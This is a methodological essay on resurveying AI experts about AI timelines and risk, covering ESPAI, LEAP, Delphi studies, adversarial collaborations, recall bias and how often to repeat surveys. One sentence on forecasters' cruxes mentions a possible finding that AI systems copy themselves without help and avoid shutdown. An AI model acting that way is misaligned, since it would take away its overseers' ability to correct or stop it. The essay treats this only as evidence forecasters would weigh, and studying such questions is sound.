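*Forecasting AI Progress* describes the first time anyone asked the same AI researchers for their forecasts twice. In 2019 the team contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI round. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to usable forecasts from 2016.

Those 49 people received the 2016 definition of HLMI again. Their combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, which put HLMI 57 years away instead of 46. The change was not statistically significant. When the researchers analyzed the two answer formats separately, they found a significant change among people given fixed years (p = 0.03) but not among people given fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). With so few people in each format, a single result of 0.03 is weak evidence. Respondents to the 2022 ESPAI round, which also used the old wording, gave almost the same date as respondents in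 2016, so any shift toward later dates by 2019 had reversed by 2022.

AI Impacts could now do this on a much larger scale. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable HLMI forecasts. If AI Impacts invited them all again, whether or not they had published recently, and a quarter replied, it would have around 400 matched respondents. It promised in the invitation to anonymize the results, so it would need respondents' permission to keep a code linking their answers across rounds.

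LEAP was designed for such comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first question that the panel answered twice, which asked panelists to rate AI's impact on the Technological Richter Scale. Panelists divide 100% probability among numbered levels, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", level 8 a "technology of the century" and level 9 a "technology of the millennium". A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities they assigned.

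| Matched panelists | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Altogether, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) raised it by more than a point and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a point. One point is the difference between a technology of the decade and one of the century. Most of the large changes canceled out, so the averages hardly moved even though a quarter of the panelists had changed their forecasts by more than a point.

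The average changes are probably not due to chance. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, those percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The margin of error would then be 0.11 points for all 264 people and somewhat wider for experts or superforecasters alone.

Some of the large individual changes may be noise, since people who are unsure can give different answers on different days. The institute could measure this by asking a few dozen panelists the same question two weeks apart, when little about AI will have changed. If 20% of them moved by more than a point, noise alone could explain most of the large changes over nine months.

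### People who leave and people who get used to the survey

Matched respondents may not be typical of the people who started. In the 2019 study, 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, although differences in background did not significantly predict who replied once the researchers considered them together. If people who expect HLMI early dropped out, the remaining group's date would be later. The 49 matched people had already given a later date in 2016, 2062 compared with 2058 for all respondents.

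This doesn't distort the change from 2062 to 2076, because the same 49 people gave both dates. The change would mislead only if the people who left had changed their minds differently from those who stayed. Someone who stops believing that AI is advancing quickly might also lose interest in surveys about it, and a panel would then show growing excitement partly because people like that had dropped out.

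Taking part in a survey can also change people's answers, which is known as *panel conditioning*. Members of LEAP receive questions about AI every month, so by the eighth wave they may have read far more about it than colleagues who never joined, and their opinions could change faster than the field's. Their answers could also change more slowly, if they remember what they said before and repeat it to seem consistent. The 2019 study has less of this problem because its respondents had taken the survey only once before, three years earlier.

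A team can detect both dropout and conditioning by adding fresh recruits, chosen in the same way as the original members. Here is an invented panel that answers the impact question in its first and eighth waves:

| Group | Average level, wave 1 | Average level, wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All original members | 7.8 | – |
| Original members who stayed | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Fresh recruits | – | 7.9 |

The members who stayed have moved up by 0.3, but the recruits, who have never taken the survey, are only 0.1 above where the original members started. The members who stayed are now 0.3 above the recruits. Dropout accounts for 0.1 of that gap, because those who stayed were already 0.1 above the original group in the first wave. The other 0.2 probably comes from conditioning, provided the people who left would have changed their minds about as much as those who stayed.

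Some recruits may have only just entered the field. The team should compare the panel with recruits who would have been eligible for the first wave, so that a change in the field's membership isn't mistaken for panel conditioning. The newcomers' answers, analyzed separately, show whether opinion in the field is changing because new people bring new views.

The comparison needs a fair number of recruits. If answers have a standard deviation of one point, comparing 200 recruits with 200 members gives a margin of error of 0.2 points, which is barely small enough to detect the conditioning in this example. A team can detect conditioning more reliably by looking for the same pattern across many questions.

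AI Impacts could already make a rougher version of this comparison. Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers have taken ESPAI before, so the team could compare their answers with those of first-time respondents in the same round. It would have to allow for the possibility that repeat respondents are more interested in the subject.

### When the same words ask something new

Panels and fresh recruits don't help if the question's meaning has changed, which can happen even when its wording stays the same. For example, ESPAI asks when AI will prove theorems that are "publishable in top mathematics journals today", and "today" meant 2016 in one round and 2023 in another.

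Another question was how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. If society had come to prioritize this research more by 2024, those respondents wanted an increase from a higher level, so the percentages understate how far opinion has moved.

The fixed-years format has the same problem. "Ten years from now" meant 2026 in the first ESPAI round and 2033 in the third. The forecast for HLMI went from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024, a fall of 27 years, but eight of those years were the time between the surveys, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. A respondent who says "about 30 years" out of habit in every round will seem to grow more pessimistic about progress, because the implied date moves later each time.

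Even if a person's view of AI stays the same, the date by which they give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance should move later as time passes without it. Someone who thinks in 2020 that HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year up to 2060 gives it a 50% chance by 2040. If it still hasn't arrived in 2030, the same view implies a 50% chance by 2045. The 2016 ESPAI forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, so if researchers had learned nothing by late 2024 except that it hadn't arrived, their 50% date should have moved a few years later. It actually moved 19 years earlier, so the change in date slightly understates how much they revised their views.

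Naming a calendar year in the question, as LEAP does with 2040, keeps the target date the same each time the survey is repeated. But that year will eventually arrive, so a team should start asking about a later year while it is still asking about the old one.

AI can also reach a milestone between surveys. The 2016 survey asked when AI would beat top players at poker, and an AI system did so in July 2019, shortly before the follow-up survey, so the team dropped the question. AI Impacts, by contrast, kept all its 2016 tasks in 2023, including any that its team thought AI could already do. Once AI has achieved a task, answers mostly show whether respondents have heard the news or think the achievement counts.

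Dropping tasks that AI has achieved also makes the average forecast later, because the remaining tasks are the ones expected to take longer. If respondents expect three tasks in 2018, 2030 and 2042, the average date is 2030. If the survey drops the first task once AI achieves it, the average becomes 2036 although nobody has changed their mind. Averages should include only tasks that appear in both rounds, as Grace and colleagues' comparison of 2022 and 2023 did.

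Questions about benchmarks can go out of date before a survey closes. LEAP's eighth wave asked about METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, and how long the longest software tasks that it finds any AI can complete 80% of the time would be by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the wave opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a model from Anthropic that reached 3.1 hours. Panelists who answered on 9 May could have known about this result, unlike those who answered in April. Recording the time of each answer lets a team compare people who answered before such an event with those who answered after it.

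The argument for keeping a question's wording, even when it is flawed, is that nobody can predict which changes will affect the answers. In the 2023 survey, asking for years instead of probabilities halved the forecast time until HLMI, though the change seems harmless. Keeping the old wording at least keeps its flaws similar from one survey to the next. For this reason AI Impacts still asks about HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, although the 40 was originally a mistake and its other timing questions use 50.

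A team that never revises its survey may end up precisely tracking something nobody wants to know. If respondents misread the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), asking it in ten more rounds will only show how the misreading changes over time.

### How the 2019 survey broke the series

*Forecasting AI Progress* contacted the 2016 respondents and also surveyed a new sample in 2019, using a new definition of HLMI for the new sample. Machines no longer had to do every task, but they had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The new definition also left out any mention of cost and the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

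These are all the dates from the two surveys, calculated with the same method:

| Who answered | Definition | Year of survey | HLMI, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2016 respondents | Old | 2016 | 2058 |
| The 49 matched respondents | Old | 2016 | 2062 |
| The 49 matched respondents | Old | 2019 | 2076 |
| New sample | Old | 2019 | not asked |
| New sample | New | 2019 | 2060 |

The researchers conclude from the dates of 2058 and 2060 that opinion was stable. But the new definition describes something easier, which should have made the date earlier. The similar dates could mean that opinion didn't change and the wording had no effect, or that experts had come to expect a later date and the easier definition offset the change. The matched respondents' later date fits the second explanation but is too uncertain to confirm it. The new sample's date is 16 years earlier than the matched respondents'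 date in the same year, and without the missing row nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the difference in respondents and how much from the definition.

The team also changed its questions about specific milestones, asking in 2016 when each would be *feasible* and in 2019 when it would be *achieved and made public*. Nobody can achieve something before it is feasible, so the change should only make dates later. The researchers argue that an earlier date in 2019 must therefore reflect a real change in beliefs. They found earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, including a best-selling novel (by about 25 years) and top performance in the Putnam mathematics competition (by 29 years).

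A wording change that can only push answers one way does less harm than one that could push them either way, but that argument fails here because the team also changed the years in the fixed-years format. People gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 and for 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. Someone who writes 10%, 50% and 90% whatever the years are would appear to expect the milestone in 20 years on the old list and in five on the new one.

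Some of the apparent optimism of 2019 probably came from the questionnaire. Among matched respondents who used the fixed-probabilities format, which has no list of years, milestone forecasts became longer (p = 0.041). ESPAI's later rounds returned to the 2016 questions, and 15 of 18 tasks had later forecast dates than in 2016.

### Running old and new wording side by side

A team can revise a question without breaking the series by giving random halves of one round the old and new versions. The difference between the halves shows the effect of the wording, because the same kind of people answer both at the same time. The team can then measure a change across three rounds as

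change of opinion = (old version, round 2 − old version, round 1) + (new version, round 3 − new version, round 2)

Suppose the old version of a question gives a forecast of 2060 in the first round. In the second round, the old version gives 2050 and the new one gives 2042. In the third, the team asks only the new version and gets 2038. The forecast moved 10 years earlier on the old version and then four years earlier on the new one, so opinion shifted by 14 years. Comparing 2060 directly with 2038 would give a shift of 22 years, but eight of those years come from the change in wording.

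AI Impacts tested a wording change on a small scale in 2023. Its question about prioritizing AI safety research came with four examples of such research, and the team wanted to add a fifth, about bias in AI systems. Half of the 1,329 people who answered saw the old list and half saw the new one. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11, so Grace and colleagues combined them. If the groups had differed, the team could still have compared answers from the half who saw the old list with those from earlier rounds.

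The sets of milestones also need to overlap between rounds. In 2023, AI Impacts kept the 32 tasks from the previous round and added seven, such as wiring a house and replicating a machine-learning paper. It can now drop tasks that AI has achieved and still have others with at least two rounds of answers.

Splitting the sample between two versions of a question lowers precision in that round, since each half has a margin of error about 1.4 times that of the full sample. Every further revision adds another comparison with its own error, so a team that edits its questions each year may accumulate too much error to detect the trend. In 2019, about 290 people in the new sample gave HLMI forecasts. Giving half of them the old definition would have filled the missing row in the table, but with only about 145 people per version, the comparison would have revealed only a large effect of the wording.

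## Finding out why opinions changed

Mowshowitz asked what had changed researchers' minds between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, or what they thought had changed them. Respondents can use a text box to say what they think changed their minds, but they may not know what actually did.

When experts explain their forecasts, they can overlook the effect of how the question was asked. In the 2023 ESPAI, asking for years instead of probabilities halved the forecast time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But if AI Impacts had asked the people who gave years why their dates were so early, they would probably have talked about chatbots rather than the answer format.

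Stated reasons are worth collecting because they show which developments researchers consider important and which claims a critic would have to answer. But if 60% of respondents said ChatGPT changed their minds, that wouldn't mean it caused 60% of the shift, or even that it changed most of those people's minds.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were. This is a problem for asking experts, "What date would you have given a year ago?", which would be the cheapest way for ESPAI to study change, since it draws a new sample for each round. *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), by the political scientist Gregory Markus, used a survey that asked Americans about several political issues in 1973. In 1982 it asked the same people for their current views and for the answers they had given nine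 years earlier. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to their 1973 answers.

A simple model shows what this does to a survey. Let *b* be the extent to which memory bends toward the present, from 0 (perfect recall) to 1 (believing one has always held one's current view). Then

remembered date = (1 − b) × old date + b × present date

remembered change = (1 − b) × real change

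If *b* is two-thirds, someone whose forecast has moved from 2060 to 2045 remembers having said 2050, and reports a shift of five years instead of 15. If *b* is 1, they report no change, and a survey that asks for reasons only from people who report a change will skip them. People can also overstate how much they changed. Someone who often tells the story of how ChatGPT shocked them may remember having been more skeptical than they were.

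A panel can measure *b* because the organizers still have the old answers. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask LEAP's members to recall their first forecast of AI's impact, then compare those recollections with the original forecasts. AI Impacts could use the result as a rough guide to how much a new sample's recollections understate change, although people may misremember dates differently from ratings.

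### Reasons that people wrote at the time

LEAP doesn't have to rely on memory, since its panelists explain their forecasts in writing when they make them. The Forecasting Research Institute analyzes the explanations from each wave, so it could compare the reasons given by the roughly 40 panelists who raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than a point, the 29 or so who lowered it by that much, and everyone else. Here is an invented result:

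| Reason in the second forecast | Raised | Little change | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can now write software | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| AI is producing scientific results | 45% | 20% | 17% |
| Companies are slow to adopt AI | 10% | 25% | 52% |

The 40 people who raised their forecasts mention software more often than any other reason, but the other groups mention it almost as often, so it doesn't explain why these 40 raised their forecasts and the others didn't. Looking only at the 40 would make software seem like the main reason for the change. Scientific results are a better candidate, because the share of people who mention them is 25 points higher among those who raised their forecasts than among those who hardly changed them, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

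The institute would also need to check the explanations panelists gave in 2025. If the people who later raised their forecasts were already writing about scientific results then, the difference may only show that they have always cared more about science. Even when a panelist gives a new reason, it may not be what changed their forecast. For example, someone who has become more impressed with AI by using it every day may look for a more respectable example when asked for an explanation.

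These explanations also give reasons for a forecast rather than for a change in it. After the panelist submits a new answer, the software could show both answers and ask about the change directly: "Last summer your forecast was 7.5, and now it is 8.1. What accounts for the difference?" Waiting until then keeps the old answer from influencing the new one. One of the options should be "Nothing in particular. I might have given either number on either day."

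### Measuring opinion before and after an event

If researchers measure opinions just before and just after an event, fewer other things can have caused a change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes such a study at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

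The 89 people who completed both surveys gave a mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment of 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. Of these, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
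|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject. The mean answer rose by only 6.4 points. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the effect look bigger than it was because each range is 20 points wide.

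Some people would have changed their answers even without the event. If random changes are equally likely in either direction, and all six downward moves were random, then about six of the upward moves were too. That leaves 23 people, roughly a quarter of the group, who seem to have become more worried because of the event. Luck is very unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If each of the 35 changes had been equally likely to go up or down, six or fewer would have gone down only about once in 17,000 tries.

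It is less clear whether the talk, the conversation or the questions persuaded them, because the second survey came after all three. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that people who had just heard an argument for danger may have felt pressure to report more of it, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares ran the event and wrote the study, and one of them was trying to persuade the audience. About 180 people attended, and 40 took only the first survey. If some of those 40 left because the talk didn't convince them, the published shift in opinion is too large.

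The organizers could have learned more by asking a random third of the audience to answer straight after the talk, another third after the conversation and the rest at the end. A further survey a month later would have shown whether the change lasted. The results are also weak evidence of how a similar event would affect AI researchers. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, and neither became more worried.

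The effect of a new AI model is harder to study this way, because nobody knows its release date far in advance and most researchers hear about it at once. A panel's organizers could prepare by inviting a random half of the members in the first week of a wave and the other half in the third. If an important model came out in the second week, they could estimate its immediate effect by comparing the two halves' answers. Comparing early and late replies without random assignment is less reliable, since people who answer promptly may hold different views from people who need reminders.

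Organizers can also show a random half of respondents a recent finding before they answer. Comparing the two halves shows how reading the finding in a survey affects people's answers. It can't show what changed opinions over the previous year, partly because many respondents will have already seen the finding.

### Showing people each other's answers

The *Delphi method* uses other people's views as the event that might change experts' opinions. Experts answer a set of questions, see anonymous results and reasons from the whole group, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the MIT study of 24 kinds of AI risk, which used this method in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

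Between rounds, the experts could see charts of everyone's ratings, each other's comments, and summaries, at least some of them written by an AI system. Some experts argued back. One wrote that others were underestimating how often users deliberately provoke toxic output from chatbots.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the feedback changed anyone's mind. Their data are public, and an analyst who had each expert's answers from every round could measure how far the ratings moved among experts who answered more than once.

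An unchanged answer would still be hard to interpret, because the survey software filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time. An expert who left a rating alone may have read the objections and rejected them, or may have just clicked through to the next page.

A changed answer also has several possible causes. The expert may have found a comment convincing, discovered that they had misread a definition, or felt uncomfortable about being far from everyone else. Saeri and colleagues regard correcting misunderstandings as one of the method's purposes, since it removes disagreement that was never real. A team could separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the numbers by varying what people see. In this invented example, the group's median is 10%, and the table follows the people who first answered 5%:

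| What they see before answering again | Average second answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| A chart of everyone's answers | 8% |
| The chart and everyone's reasons | 9% |

In this example, chance accounts for half a point of the movement, the chart for 2.5 points, and the reasons for one point. Most of the change therefore comes from learning what other people think, rather than why they think it.

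Other versions of the method include a live discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses one in which each expert makes a private estimate with a written rationale, discusses the results with the group, and then makes a second estimate. The experts need not agree. Discussion lets people ask about a reason they don't understand, but it also reveals who holds it, so a famous researcher's opinion may have extra influence.

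### When people who disagree spend weeks arguing

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method can't. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this on AI risk, and the participants' views hardly converged.

The institute already had reason to expect difficulty. Karger and colleagues found that participants' views converged very little in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, although they had months to argue and could earn rewards for being persuasive. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

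For its next project, the institute recruited a smaller group with more extreme disagreements. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how 22 people spent eight weeks on the subject in April and May 2023. Eleven were worried about AI, all of them experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were skeptics, including nine superforecasters. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives their median probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

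| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Measured in percentage points, nearly all the change seems to have been in the worried group's estimate. Measured in odds, the two groups' changes were closer in size. The worried group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the skeptics' odds rose by a fifth. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the skeptics'.

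Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates. They could be wrong, but the study can't show whether they are, because it had no similar group that only made two forecasts eight weeks apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides were talking past each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader of the institute's post noted that the skeptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, which came first in that group's own summary.

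Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the worried and 90% among the skeptics. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the skeptics. They gave fairly similar probabilities to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, 40% among the worried and 30% among the skeptics.

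Evidence could in principle resolve these disagreements, because they are about what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly concludes that guests discussing AI risk on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* differed more over causes and predictions than over moral values.

The lack of convergence is only limited evidence about who is right. One commenter on the institute's post suggested that the worried group relies on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has more to explain than someone who predicts continuity. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. This reply gives the worried group a reason to lower its estimates somewhat, though the skeptics' good records on short-range questions may not carry over to 2100.

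Recorded forecasts are especially useful in this kind of project because people struggle to say whether they have changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars answered when asked whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

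### Asking in advance what would change someone's mind

The participants in the institute's project also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They concentrated on questions that would have answers by 2030 and found none that explained most of the disagreement. The median pair of participants had estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected one of the best cruxes to close about 1.2 points of that gap, or 5%.

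The skeptics and the worried participants shared a crux: whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried participants would be less worried if several more years of progress produced no such finding. The two groups' other cruxes were mostly different. The worried group's best ones were about AI safety research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI's abilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

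To find out how much an observation would matter to someone, a survey needs four numbers: their current probability of a catastrophe, *p*; the chance *q* that they will see the observation; and their probability of a catastrophe if they see it, *p₁*, and if they don't, *p₀*. These have to satisfy

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10%, thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will report such a finding by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 30% if it did. To be consistent, the researcher must lower the estimate to 5% if METR doesn't report one. Answering "30% if it happens, and still 10% if it doesn't" is inconsistent because the absence of a report is also evidence.

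A simple measure of how much the observation matters is the average distance the researcher expects to move:

expected movement = q × |p₁ − p| + (1 − q) × |p₀ − p| = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points

The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates its measure, the *value of information*, with a hypothetical forecaster. In its example, the forecaster puts the risk at 3% and would still say 3% after a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people. The cyberattack question therefore has a value of zero for that forecaster.

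Evidence that matters to both sides may not bring them together. Take two invented people:

| | Worried | Skeptical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of the finding | 40% | 10% | |
| Risk if it happens | 26% | 5.5% | 20.5 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 16% | 0.5% | 15.5 points |

The finding would make the skeptic more than five times as worried, but the gap in percentage points would still widen. As a ratio, the gap would shrink from 20 times to about five. A team should report both measures, because a skeptic who starts near zero can change their mind a lot while moving only a few percentage points.

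In a recurring survey, the observation has to be one that people can check by a later round. LEAP already has a suitable subject in METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time. In spring 2026, the median expert thought there was an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The institute could ask:

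1. "What is the probability that METR will report an eight-hour result by the end of 2027?"
2. "If it does, what probability will you give to HLMI by 2040?"
3. "If it doesn't, what probability will you give?"

Respondents would also state their current probability of HLMI by 2040. A probability is easier to check than a 50% date, because the formula above doesn't apply to dates.

When the time came, the institute would ask for the probability again without reminding people of their prediction. Other news will have affected them in the meantime, so it would need to compare people who had expected the result to move them with people who hadn't. Suppose METR reports an eight-hour result:

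| What people had predicted | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| The result would move them | +8 points | +5 points |
| The result wouldn't move them | 0 points | +2 points |

If the other news affected both groups equally, it explains two of the five points. The result itself then moved the first group by about three points, less than half of what they had predicted. They may have exaggerated how open they were to evidence, or found reasons to discount the result once they saw it. A text box could help distinguish these explanations. The answers would be easier to interpret than usual, because the institute would already know what each person had thought the result would mean.

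Asking experts to predict how news would change their opinions could affect how they react to it. Someone who predicted an eight-point change may then report one to look consistent. The institute could ask only a random half of the panel for predictions and check whether that half reacted differently to the same news.

In the project with worried and skeptical participants, another strong crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. LEAP's published results give panelists evidence of this. The institute could measure the influence of those results by withholding the previous wave's results from a random half of the panel until they had submitted their new forecasts, though it couldn't stop them from reading the results online.

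## How often to ask again

If a survey team asks again too soon, it will mostly measure chance differences between one group of respondents and the next. If it waits too long, people will go on quoting a number that researchers no longer believe. Mowshowitz suggested about six months because AI was moving so fast. For a survey, though, what matters is how fast opinion about AI moves, and how small a change the team can detect:

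shortest useful interval = smallest detectable change / speed at which opinion moves

For example, if a team can only detect shifts of at least four years in a forecast date, and the date moves two years earlier every year, there is little point in asking again within two years.

### The smallest detectable change

Suppose *n* people answer in each round, and their answers have a standard deviation of *SD*. If the team draws a new sample each time, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

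SD × √(2/n)

The 2 is there because both averages contain sampling error. In a panel, some of that error cancels. A researcher who always gives dates 30 years later than everyone else raises both averages equally and has no effect on the change between them. If *r* is the correlation between people's answers in the two rounds, the standard error is

SD × √(2 × (1 − r)/n)

A measured change is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true change were exactly that large, the team would find a significant result only half the time, because the measured change is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To have an 80% chance of finding it, which statisticians call 80% power, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

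smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

Here is an illustrative case with a standard deviation of 20 years and 400 answers per round:

| | New samples | Panel with *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the change | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Smallest detectable change | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

A standard deviation of 20 years is realistic for most of the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but not for all of them. Adamczewski reports that when AI Impacts asked people in 2023 for the number of years until an even chance of HLMI, the 15th percentile was 7 years, the median 20 and the 85th percentile 50. A bell curve with a standard deviation of about 21 years has the same distance between the 15th and 85th percentiles. But a few people gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean to 1,310 years, so a team can't compare means. It could compare medians instead.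 For bell-shaped data, the standard error of the median is about 25% larger than that of the mean, so the smallest detectable change with new samples would be about five years instead of four.

The panel's advantage depends on the correlation *r*, which a team would have to measure. If *r* is 0.5, the smallest detectable change rises from 2.2 to 2.8 years. The correlation will probably fall as the rounds get further apart, since people have more time to change their minds in different directions.

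Grace and colleagues' comparison of the 2022 and 2023 rounds was less precise than the example. Their 95% interval for the shift in the HLMI date was 7.6 to 17.4 years, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 years and a smallest detectable change of about seven years. The comparison covered only one answer format, and the 2022 sample was fairly small.

### How fast opinion has moved

Dividing the four-year figure by the speeds observed in ESPAI gives very different intervals:

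| Period | Shift in HLMI date | Time between rounds | Shortest useful interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | 6 years | 24 years |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | about 14 months | 4 months |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years earlier | 14 months | 11 months |

With the panel in the example, the intervals would be about 13 years, two months and six months.

The 24-year interval is fragile because it depends on a one-year shift in the forecast date. Grace (2022) gave the second round's HLMI date as 2059 instead of 2060, which would halve the interval to 12 years. She also described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, which includes the six years between the surveys. Using that figure would give an interval of three years.

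The bigger problem is that a team learns how fast opinion is moving only afterwards. In 2022 AI Impacts had only the shift since 2016 to work from, and by the formula its next survey would have been due in 2046. The forecast date then moved by 13 years in fourteen months. Someone planning the next round in early 2024 would have calculated a wait of four months, but opinion then moved less than half as fast as before.

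Even the speed of past change is uncertain. If the true shift between 2022 and 2023 was between 7.6 and 17.4 years, the interval was between three and seven months. A small net change can also hide a larger movement that reversed, as may have happened between 2016 and 2022.

Mowshowitz's suggestion of six months was reasonable given what he knew in January 2024. If opinion moved steadily after the 2023 round, the HLMI date had shifted by about three years by July 2024. A survey with 400 new respondents could easily have missed this shift, but one with 1,714 HLMI answers, as in 2023, could have detected a shift of about two years under the assumptions in the example.

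Other questions need longer intervals. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose by 2.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 400 new respondents are enough to detect a change of about five points. At the 2023–2024 rate, a change that large takes nearly three years. A team that asks this question every few months will mostly publish noise, and journalists will report on it.

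### Why frequent rounds need so many respondents

Halving the interval between survey rounds halves the change a team has to detect, so the team needs four times as many answers per round. With twice as many rounds, it needs eight times as many answers a year.

The table shows how many answers each round would need to detect the change since the previous one, if the HLMI date kept moving at its 2023–2024 speed and the standard deviation were 20 years:

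| Interval | New samples | Panel with *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 340 | 100 |
| Six months | 1,370 | 410 |
| Three months | 5,500 | 1,600 |
| One month | 49,000 | 15,000 |

AI Impacts invited fewer than 20,000 researchers in 2024, and about 2,000 replied. It could not have found enough people to survey a new sample every quarter, let alone every month.

A team that surveys people monthly could fit a straight line through a year of results instead of comparing neighboring months. With 800 answers in total, two rounds of 400, a year apart, could detect a four-year shift in the answers. Thirteen monthly batches of about 62 people could detect only a steady shift of about six years or more, because the batches in the middle of the year add little information about the slope. But the monthly batches could show roughly when a large change happened, while two yearly rounds can't distinguish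 a gradual shift from a sudden jump.

LEAP contacts its panelists about once a month but does not repeat every question that often. The Forecasting Research Institute waited nine months before repeating the panel's question about AI's impact by 2040. By then the average expert's forecast had risen by 0.20 points, and the share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level had risen from 38% to 53%.

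Waiting nine months to ask again seems to have been about right. Individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points, so with 264 matched people the smallest detectable change is about 0.16 points. At the rate the experts' opinions moved, a change of that size takes about seven months. Detecting a change among the experts alone would take somewhat longer, because some of the 264 were superforecasters and a smaller sample can only detect larger changes. Asking every month would have taken panelists' time that the institute used for other subjects.

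### The delay between asking and publishing

Readers care how old the answers are when they see them, which depends on the delay in publishing as well as the interval between rounds. If a team surveys people every *T* months and publishes the results *D* months later, the newest available answers are *D* months old on the day of publication and *D* + *T* months old just before the next results come out. On average,

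age of newest published answers = D + T/2

| Time between rounds | Delay | Average age of newest published answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 6 months | 21 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 5 months |

A team with a 21-month delay would gain only three months by surveying people twice as often, but 19 months by publishing after two.

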